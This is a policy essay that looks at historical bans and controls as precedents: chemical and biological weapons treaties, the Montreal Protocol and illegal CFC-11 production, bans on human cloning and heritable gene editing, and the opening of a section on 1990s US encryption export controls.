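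In its November 2026 speech, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. It cited a Ukrainian investigation that concluded Russian troops were using riot control agents on the battlefield. The convention lets police use these agents but forbids armies to fight with them. Britain wants the OPCW to establish independently who is responsible.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspections on its territory in 1972, and the American and British governments thought a ban without them was better than none. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the power to veto any investigation.

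The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The secret programme, which also included military and agricultural laboratories, eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. They worked on weapons using anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. The programme was far larger than the American one that President Richard Nixon had closed in 1969.

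Outsiders got one strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to visit, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Satellite photographs could not settle the question, because laboratories and fermenters look much the same whether they are meant for vaccines or weapons.

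Insiders eventually exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts toured four sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for producing vaccines, but their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

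The 1991 tour suggests that ordinary inspections would have raised more suspicion without proving anything. Inspectors did better in Iraq, where they had extraordinary powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq couldn't explain the difference, and in 1995 it admitted making biological weapons. But getting that admission took four years, and few governments would accept such inspections unless they had lost a war.

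### The failed protocol and the present talks

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, members began negotiating a protocol to add verification to the biological treaty. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, and to accept routine visits and investigations of suspected cheating. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would expose secrets of defensive research and of drug companies. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits because it thought they could give away valuable strains and processes. The talks collapsed that year.

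Supporters of the protocol thought even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and riskier. The Soviet case partly supports them, since the staff of a fake vaccine factory would have had to fool visitors year after year. The American objection is also reasonable, because a clean report on a guilty country could falsely reassure its neighbours.

Members agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again, in a working group that decides by consensus. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, 2025) and was still negotiating in August 2026. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegates had by then agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, and that an Italian ambassador warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without a deal.

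The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections, and the United States has questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Members also disagree about export controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse sales.

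The draft would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation, and set out what further talks on verification might cover. Even a successful session would not start inspections.

For now, the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate, as he did at Ghouta, but only after somebody reports that a weapon has been used. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked for a review of the rules for these investigations, which date from 1990, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). A review could update the rules, but it could also make investigations harder to start, which would benefit governments that expect to be investigated.

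### Did states give up only what they didn't need?

Sceptics say these bans were easy because the weapons were nearly useless. Poison gas depends on the wind, and soldiers can wear masks. In the First World War it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers, about 1% of the military dead. Germs take days to act and may infect the attacker's own side. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, his advisers told him the United States could rely on its nuclear arsenal instead. The great powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which they consider useful.

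This explains much about the United States but less about other countries. The Soviet Union is unlikely to have employed so many people to work on weapons it thought worthless. Iraq used gas heavily against Iran in the 1980s, with some success against poorly protected troops, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with it at Halabja in 1988. Syria used chlorine and sarin to drive people out of rebel areas. American trials in the 1960s also suggested that biological weapons could be effective over large areas. This gave the United States, as a nuclear power, a reason to want a ban, since biological weapons might offer poorer countries a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons.

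Fear of retaliation explains much of when states have used chemical weapons and when they have held back. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Most victims of Iraqi and Syrian chemical attacks could not do so either.

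But fear of retaliation doesn't explain everything either. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, and American planners considered using gas on Iwo Jima, which might have saved many American lives, but President Franklin Roosevelt refused. The political scientist Richard Price argues that a moral taboo had grown up around gas, starting with an 1899 declaration against gas shells. States adopted that declaration before anyone had tried such shells in a major war, so they cannot have done so because the shells had proved useless. Once the First World War began, states violated the declaration's intent and soon its wording too. The taboo has probably been strongest when states also had another reason for restraint.

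The effect of inspections is easiest to see in the destruction of stockpiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of what they had. Inspections were therefore not the reason they chose to disarm, but they let each country, and everyone else, see that both were doing it.

Inspections alone do not explain how often chemical and biological weapons have been used. States have used chemical weapons repeatedly since the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, took effect. No government is known to have fought a war with biological weapons since the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not, took effect in 1975. CBW Events credits the biological convention with a major part in keeping such weapons from spreading, but the difficulty of controlling them on a battlefield is at least as likely an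 explanation. The comparison is also unfair to the chemical inspectors, because secret biological work is much easier to hide and some of it may still be unknown.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Both treaties bind states, but Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan, some of them trained scientists, and a great deal of money. It tried to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and failed. It then turned to sarin, killing eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks injured thousands more.

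The biological ban had been in force in Japan for over a decade, backed by a Japanese law, but the cult still tried to make biological weapons. The chemical convention wasn't yet in force, and no Japanese law specifically prohibited making sarin. Police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound months before the subway attack and were still preparing a raid when it happened. Parliament outlawed sarin within weeks of the attack.

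The Chemical Weapons Convention now requires every member to make it a crime for private individuals to develop or possess chemical weapons, which allows police to act before an attack. The convention's inspectors would probably not have found Aum's factory, because the cult would not have declared it. They might have visited if another government had demanded a challenge inspection, but Japan's police were far better placed to search it.

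The bans make it harder for a group to obtain a finished weapon. Aum had to build its own factory, which never produced the large quantities its leaders wanted, and terrorists cannot steal from a stockpile that a government has destroyed. But the Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, which still leaves some material within reach of insiders. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial.

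## Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer

Banning sarin cost industry very little, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable, and millions of people used them every day. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that don't burn, aren't poisonous and were cheap to make. Companies began using them in refrigerators around 1930, in place of toxic or flammable gases. They later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and asthma inhalers, and to clean microchips.

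In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it again, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, and probably smaller harvests.

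### From spray cans to a treaty

The United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries introduced the first CFC bans in the late 1970s, covering aerosol spray cans. According to the economist Eugénie Dugoua in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), these bans cost almost nothing because companies could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. CFCs were harder to replace in other uses. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to freeze those uses, American industry blocked the plan.

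In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they had 13 years of research but no proof that CFCs had caused the hole and no count of people harmed. A scientific panel did not firmly attribute the hole to CFCs until March 1988. Requiring evidence of concrete harm might have delayed the treaty for years, though Thierer's exception for catastrophic and irreversible harm might have allowed it.

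The treaty might never have been agreed. President Ronald Reagan overruled opponents in his own administration to approve it, and some people think his skin cancers influenced him. Britain had been the main opponent in Europe, but its presidency of the European Community ended before the final talks, and supporters of controls then led the European side.

### How the treaty works

The 1987 text required only a partial cut, which members later tightened.

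| Meeting | CFC deadline for richer countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by 1998 | Ten extra years for poorer countries |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | A fund for poorer countries, which must stop by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 | First limits on HCFCs, a group of substitutes |
| Kigali, 2016 | Unchanged | Cuts in HFCs, a later group of substitutes |

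Members can set an earlier deadline for a chemical already on the list without each country ratifying the change. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Panels of scientists and engineers report regularly on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes work.

China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to pay for expensive substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had largely caused. They joined only after members agreed to set up the fund. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) gives the amount for 2027–2029 as $695 million. That would be a cut of 28%, but the figure may be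 a misprint, since it is $965 million with the first two digits swapped.

Because poorer countries had extra time, CFCs remained legal to make in some countries after richer ones had stopped, and in the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes into the United States.

The treaty bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and it also threatened a ban on goods made with them. A country that stayed out would lose customers, and a manufacturer could not escape the rules by moving there. Dugoua thinks these limits made the treaty binding in practice, because they removed the advantage of staying out. Every UN member state has now joined. The fund and the trade limits both encouraged countries to join, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

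The treaty also allows exemptions for essential uses that have no workable alternative. The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which continued to use CFCs for more than a decade after manufacturers stopped using them in refrigerators. When the United States banned CFC inhalers containing albuterol, a common asthma drug, at the end of 2008, patients lost the cheap generic versions. The average out-of-pocket cost for privately insured patients rose from about $14 per prescription in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. Aircraft still carry halon 1301, a fire-fighting gas, for lack of effective alternatives, according to the *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) from IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations.

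A much larger exemption covers feedstocks, the controlled chemicals that factories turn into other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that factories would use less of it over time. Instead, its use rose 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of it escapes. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, according to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In November 2025, members postponed a decision on feedstocks.

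### What the ban achieved

Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty. KT Press reports that the world has now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, while UNEP (2022), the UN's environment agency, put the figure at nearly 99%. Neither percentage includes feedstocks, because the treaty doesn't count them as consumption.

Recovery takes much longer, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, cited in the UN weather agency WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Scientists have since prepared a new assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment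 of Ozone Depletion* (2026). *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, November 2026) reported that researchers expected the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres during its worst weeks, the seventh largest in 48 years of records. An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, had prolonged the loss of ozone; the chemicals had not returned. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their peak level, reached in about 2000. Since then their level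 over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the hole appeared.

Scientists understand the chemistry, so they can estimate the harm averted better than in most of the other cases. In a NASA simulation published in 2009, CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Phasing them out and protecting plants from the extra ultraviolet light could avoid about 2.5°C of warming by 2100, according to an analysis cited in *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express.

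The weak point in these estimates is the assumption that CFC use would have kept growing for decades without the treaty. Once scientists had linked the ozone hole to CFCs, many governments would probably have restricted them anyway, so the treaty deserves credit for only part of the harm averted.

The substitutes also caused some harm. HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products, still destroy some ozone, so members agreed to phase them out too. HFCs don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment, countries are to cut their use of HFCs by 80% by 2047, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

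### Whether the substitutes came first

Some people think the ban was easy because industry already had replacements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the treaty. If so, governments merely banned a product that companies were ready to give up.

In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It then spent years opposing regulation. DuPont and other manufacturers started looking for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and no new regulation seemed to be coming.

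In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported an international limit on CFCs. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The company may have changed its position because the science had become more worrying, because a treaty, unlike an American law, would bind its European competitors, and because it might profit from selling the substitutes. But in early March 1988 its chairman still told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after the scientific panel blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

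Dugoua studied how the treaty affected research. She searched American patents and more than 1.8 million scientific articles for 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Mentions of these chemicals rose sharply after 1987, but they might have risen anyway if chemical research was growing in general. She therefore compared the 14 chemicals with 28 others from an American list of hazardous air pollutants, which also have many industrial uses but were unconnected with the ozone problem. Mentions of the two groups had followed similar trends before 1987.

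Before the treaty, each substitute appeared in an average of 5.4 patents a year. Between 1988 and 1992, this average rose by about 21 more than it did for the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400%. The increase for scientific articles was more than 500%.

This method counts a patent three times if it mentions three substitutes, and nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate, counting each document once and comparing the total with a mix of other pollutants, weighted to match the substitutes' record before the treaty. In this estimate, patents increased by about 135% and articles by about 180%. These smaller figures are safer to quote, and they still mean that research more than doubled.

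The number of patents climbed gradually over several years after the signing. If companies had made the inventions earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, they should have filed a burst of patents straight away. Consumer pressure is also an unlikely explanation, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that were not used in consumer products.

It is harder to separate the treaty's effect from that of the scientific news, which arrived at almost the same time. The panel's finding in March 1988 would have led companies to expect stricter laws even without the Montreal Protocol, and it had no bearing on the comparison chemicals. Dugoua's estimates also include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that followed. They are good evidence that companies responded to the prospect of a ban, but they can't isolate the effect of the 1987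 signing.

Only some products had substitutes ready before the ban. Pump sprays already existed before the aerosol bans, and those bans led to hardly any new research. For refrigerators and air conditioners, chemists had known of the most promising molecules for decades, but companies still had to check that they were safe, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them. They did most of that work after 1987. Companies could meet the modest first cuts partly by recycling CFCs and wasting less, which gave them time for the research. As that research lowered the expected cost of further cuts, governments found it easier to agree on a complete ban.

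### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010, and emissions should then have kept falling as less gas remained to leak from old foam and equipment. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US government's atmospheric agency, NOAA, and his colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Governments were declaring almost no production, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 illegally.

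Montzka's team used measurements from remote stations, which show the world total but not exactly where the gas comes from. Other scientists used stations in South Korea and Japan, where concentrations jump when the wind arrives from a polluted area, and traced that air to its source with weather models. Roughly half the global increase came from eastern China, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Scientists could not locate the rest, partly because many industrial regions have no station nearby. Meanwhile, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

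After the Chinese government cracked down, eastern China's CFC-11 emissions fell to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below the 2014–2017 average, according to Science News. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*.

Exposure probably contributed to this fall, but some of the fall may have come before the first public report in May 2018. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11*, infer from related chemicals in the air that Chinese production fell during 2017 and 2018. They think the world avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. But foam and other products in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and much of it will eventually leak out.

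The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, and the illegal CFC-11 did not appear in those reports. Scientists found it because the gas escapes and spreads around the world, whereas uranium in a sealed container leaves no such trace. They still took more than five years to notice and report the rise in emissions, and the violators could sell their foam in the meantime.

Detecting violations in this way also requires enough measuring stations. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the monitoring network was shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Scientists already have to explain another discrepancy, between the HFC-23 emissions that governments report and those indicated by air measurements. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common HCFC.

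## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

No instrument can show outsiders that a fertility clinic has implanted a cloned or gene-edited embryo, whereas air samples helped scientists find illegal CFC-11. The methods are published, and many laboratories own the equipment. Even so, nobody has shown that a human clone exists, and the only known gene-edited children are three from one Chinese experiment, which became public in 2018.

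Reproductive cloning means producing a child with almost the same DNA as an existing person. A scientist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from that person, and a doctor transfers the resulting embryo to a womb. Therapeutic cloning starts the same way, but researchers take stem cells from the embryo and nobody becomes pregnant.

Gene editing changes chosen stretches of DNA, usually with CRISPR, a molecular tool that scientists developed in 2012. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) distinguishes heritable editing, which uses an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, from laboratory editing of embryos, eggs or sperm that nobody intends to use for reproduction. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the change on to later generations. Somatic editing changes cells such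 as those in a patient's blood or liver, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

### Bans after Dolly the sheep

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning the next month. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning in 2001, and many other countries passed similar laws. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to ban all human cloning, but the Senate did not agree, partly because many senators wanted to allow therapeutic cloning. Some American states ban reproductive cloning, but no federal law specifically does.

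The same disagreement prevented a treaty. In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration asking states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain, China, India and others voted against it because they read it as a call to end therapeutic cloning too. There was therefore no binding ban even on reproductive cloning, although Singapore's delegate said, according to the UN record, that there was still unanimity that it should be banned.

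### Rules on editing embryos

Laws against heritable editing are more common than news reports suggest. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, looked for policies in 106 countries:

| | Heritable editing | Laboratory editing only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, sometimes with exceptions | 75 | 23 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
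| No policy found | 28 | 66 |

The 75 include members of the Oviedo Convention, a treaty that binds 29 European countries. The survey's supplementary tables give no rule on heritable editing for some countries, including Cuba, Uganda, Tanzania and Peru, though Peru bans cloning. The survey left out more than 80 other countries. Some of the 75 had only guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* put China, India, Ireland and Japan in that group in 2020.

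The United States blocks heritable editing through a clause in federal spending bills. A clinical trial of a new treatment needs an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which normally takes effect 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. Since late 2015, the clause has forbidden the FDA to acknowledge any application involving embryos with a heritable genetic modification. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never begin. Congress has to keep renewing the clause. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it from a draft bill, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

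Funders, journals and professional bodies added their own rules. The US National Institutes of Health does not fund embryo editing, and China's main science foundation does not fund heritable editing. In 2015 the journals Nature and Science rejected a paper by Huang Junjiu, whose team in China had edited embryos that could not have developed into babies. Another journal published it. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be wrong to start pregnancies with edited embryos until scientists had settled the safety problems and society broadly agreed.

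Scientific bodies later softened their position. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said heritable editing might one day be acceptable for some serious diseases, under strict oversight. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. He wanted to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV usually uses to enter cells. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three children, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019).

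The babies did not need editing to avoid infection from their fathers, because clinics can wash the virus out of semen before fertilisation. One of the first two babies, who were twins, also kept a working copy of the gene and so was probably not protected.

China's guidelines had prohibited such experiments since 2003, but He Jiankui's team forged a certificate of ethical approval. KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* reports that the team also faked blood tests because China barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. The doctors who implanted the embryos did not know about the editing, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

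Several American scientists knew something about He Jiankui's plans, and some advised him against going ahead, but none warned the public. Outsiders learned of the twins in November 2018, when a journalist uncovered the project and He Jiankui announced the births just before a second international summit in Hong Kong. Professional disapproval had not stopped him, and scientists had no obvious place to report a colleague in another country.

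Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment, and Chinese authorities began an investigation at once. The guidelines carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague received two years in prison, and another received a suspended sentence of 18 months.

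In December 2020, China filled the gap in its law by making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. National ethical guidelines issued in 2024 rule out any clinical research on heritable editing for now.

The World Health Organization proposed international rules in 2021, including a confidential way to report wrongdoing, and promised to review progress after three years. It had not published that review by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

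### The moratorium call and the start-ups

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and ISCT's American counterpart called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes the practice as too risky and ethically fraught to use on patients. The three organisations' safety concerns may be right, but their members include companies that sell somatic treatments. These companies might lose public trust after another scandal and might one day lose customers to embryo editing.

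The call for a moratorium has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes. The three groups repeated it that November in response to news about start-ups, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) made the case again in August.

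Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* identifies three companies that were considering embryo editing in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Preventive, based in San Francisco, has raised $30 million from investors including OpenAI head Sam Altman. It has considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of press reports. Preventive's founder says the company has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its safety results before considering a trial.

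Origin was at an early stage when a reporter visited in September 2026 for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Its scientists were testing editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie hoped to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to drop the spending clause, which was still in force.

Safety remains a serious obstacle to heritable gene editing. According to a June 2026 news report listed by ISCT, base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA, corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others. An edit may also reach only some of an embryo's cells, so testing a few cells can miss a fault in the rest.

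Governments have mostly tightened their rules since the start-ups appeared. Japan's earlier prohibition carried no penalties, but in July 2026 the country passed a criminal ban that takes effect in July 2027, according to UA.News (2026), citing News-Medical. The ban does not cover basic research or somatic treatment. A section of South Africa's 2024 research guidelines seemed to encourage heritable editing, but the country's ethics council withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A meeting in October 2026 began a wider consultation on whether to allow the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

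### Why so few people have tried

Moral revulsion probably explains why governments banned cloning so quickly, but it explains restrictions on heritable gene editing less well. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 19% approved of doing so to raise intelligence. Attitudes can also change after a technique works. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) horrified many people before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and it now accounts for 2.6% of American births.

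Medical risk gives scientists and doctors a strong reason to wait even if they have no moral objection. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted embryos in more than 60 surrogate mothers, and two babies survived. Few doctors would accept such odds in human pregnancies. But this reason will weaken if the techniques improve, as several of the professional statements imply by recommending only a delay.

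Demand for cloning and heritable editing is also small. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, so hardly anyone needs a clone. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already use IVF and have a clinic test the embryos. If one parent has a single faulty copy of a gene that causes disease on its own, about half of the embryos won't have the faulty copy. If both parents are healthy carriers of a disease that takes two faulty copies, about three-quarters of the embryos won't have the disease. Editing would be the only way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents in the rare cases where every embryo is affected, such as when both parents have the same disease that takes two faulty copies.

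Embryo testing can still fail couples who produce few embryos. If each embryo has a 50% chance of being affected, there is about a 6% chance that all four of a couple's embryos are affected, but a 25% chance if they have only two. NPR interviewed a couple who went through several rounds of IVF to avoid passing on an inherited cancer risk, got one healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy. They have invested in Origin and donated embryos to it. But patient groups are not pursuing embryo editing and care more about access to existing treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's (2026) summary of Undark's reporting. The center campaigns against heritable editing. Demand could grow a great deal if parents wanted editing for height or intelligence, which some companies already screen embryos for.

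Finally, anyone who wants to make an edited baby needs a fertility clinic, and in many countries a clinic could lose its licence for helping. He Jiankui had to deceive the doctors he depended on. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but he did not get official approval and has not gone ahead.

But people can travel to clinics abroad, as three-person IVF shows. This technique helps women avoid passing on diseases of the mitochondria, which produce a cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own. A doctor moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Fortune (2016) reported that an American team did the procedure in Mexico because the United States had not authorised it, and that a boy was born in 2016. A later investigation by the health news site STAT found that clinics in countries without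 regulation now offer three-person IVF routinely, according to a November 2026 summary on the Center for Genetics and Society's website.

Three-person IVF had willing patients and doctors who thought it safe enough, and national bans mostly moved it to other countries. The same could happen with heritable editing once somebody shows that it works. The bans on reproductive cloning have faced much less pressure, so their success is weak evidence that the bans on editing will last.

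Compliance may be worse than it looks. In 2002, a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. An edited child would look like any other, so a clinic that kept quiet might escape notice for years.

### What advanced alongside the bans

Somatic editing advanced quickly while heritable editing was off limits. The first human trial using CRISPR began in China in 2016, and more than 80 had been registered by 2023. In December 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, the first treatment made with CRISPR, for sickle cell disease in patients aged 12 and over. Doctors edit the patient's blood stem cells outside the body and return them.

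In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby boy the first gene-editing treatment designed for a single patient. He had a rare disorder that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood. The treatment corrected one letter of DNA in his liver cells, and the team had designed, made and tested it in about six months.

Gene therapies often cost millions of dollars per patient, and they can be dangerous. A six-year-old girl in Shanghai died in March 2025, a week after experimental editing for a developmental disorder. Investigators later found that the researchers had not promptly reported signs of liver damage in animal tests, and two of the researchers lost their jobs, according to El Demócrata's *Despiden a investigadores en China tras muerte en ensayo de edición genética* (2026). KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients helped by somatic editing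 can still pass the mutation to their children.

The bans on heritable editing do not seem to have slowed somatic treatments, because almost none of them covered such treatments. Prominent scientists who called for a moratorium after He Jiankui's experiment said that somatic work should continue. The bans may have helped by steering money and researchers towards somatic editing, or by preventing a scandal that would have turned the public against all gene editing. But researchers already had good reasons to prefer somatic treatments, which have more potential patients and an established route to approval. There was also a scandal in 2018, and Casgevy, a somatic treatment, still reached patients five years later. The bans therefore probably made little difference to somatic treatments.

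The American spending clause did hold back three-person IVF, because it covers any heritable genetic modification. Britain legalised the technique in 2015 and licenses each case separately. By July 2025 doctors there had reported eight births, while American women who wanted the treatment still had to go abroad.

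## Encryption software and other export bans that failed

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country. This is the closest precedent for restricting AI software, because software can cross a border in seconds and every copy works as well as the original. By contrast, a couple who want a fertility treatment that is illegal at home have to travel to a clinic that offers it.

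Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit (binary digit) in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all takes an eavesdropper twice as long.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, demonstrated a machine that cost less than $250,000 and could try about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, the key lengths in the American rules offered very different protection:

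| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | When companies could generally export it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds | By 1994 |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days | From late 1998 |
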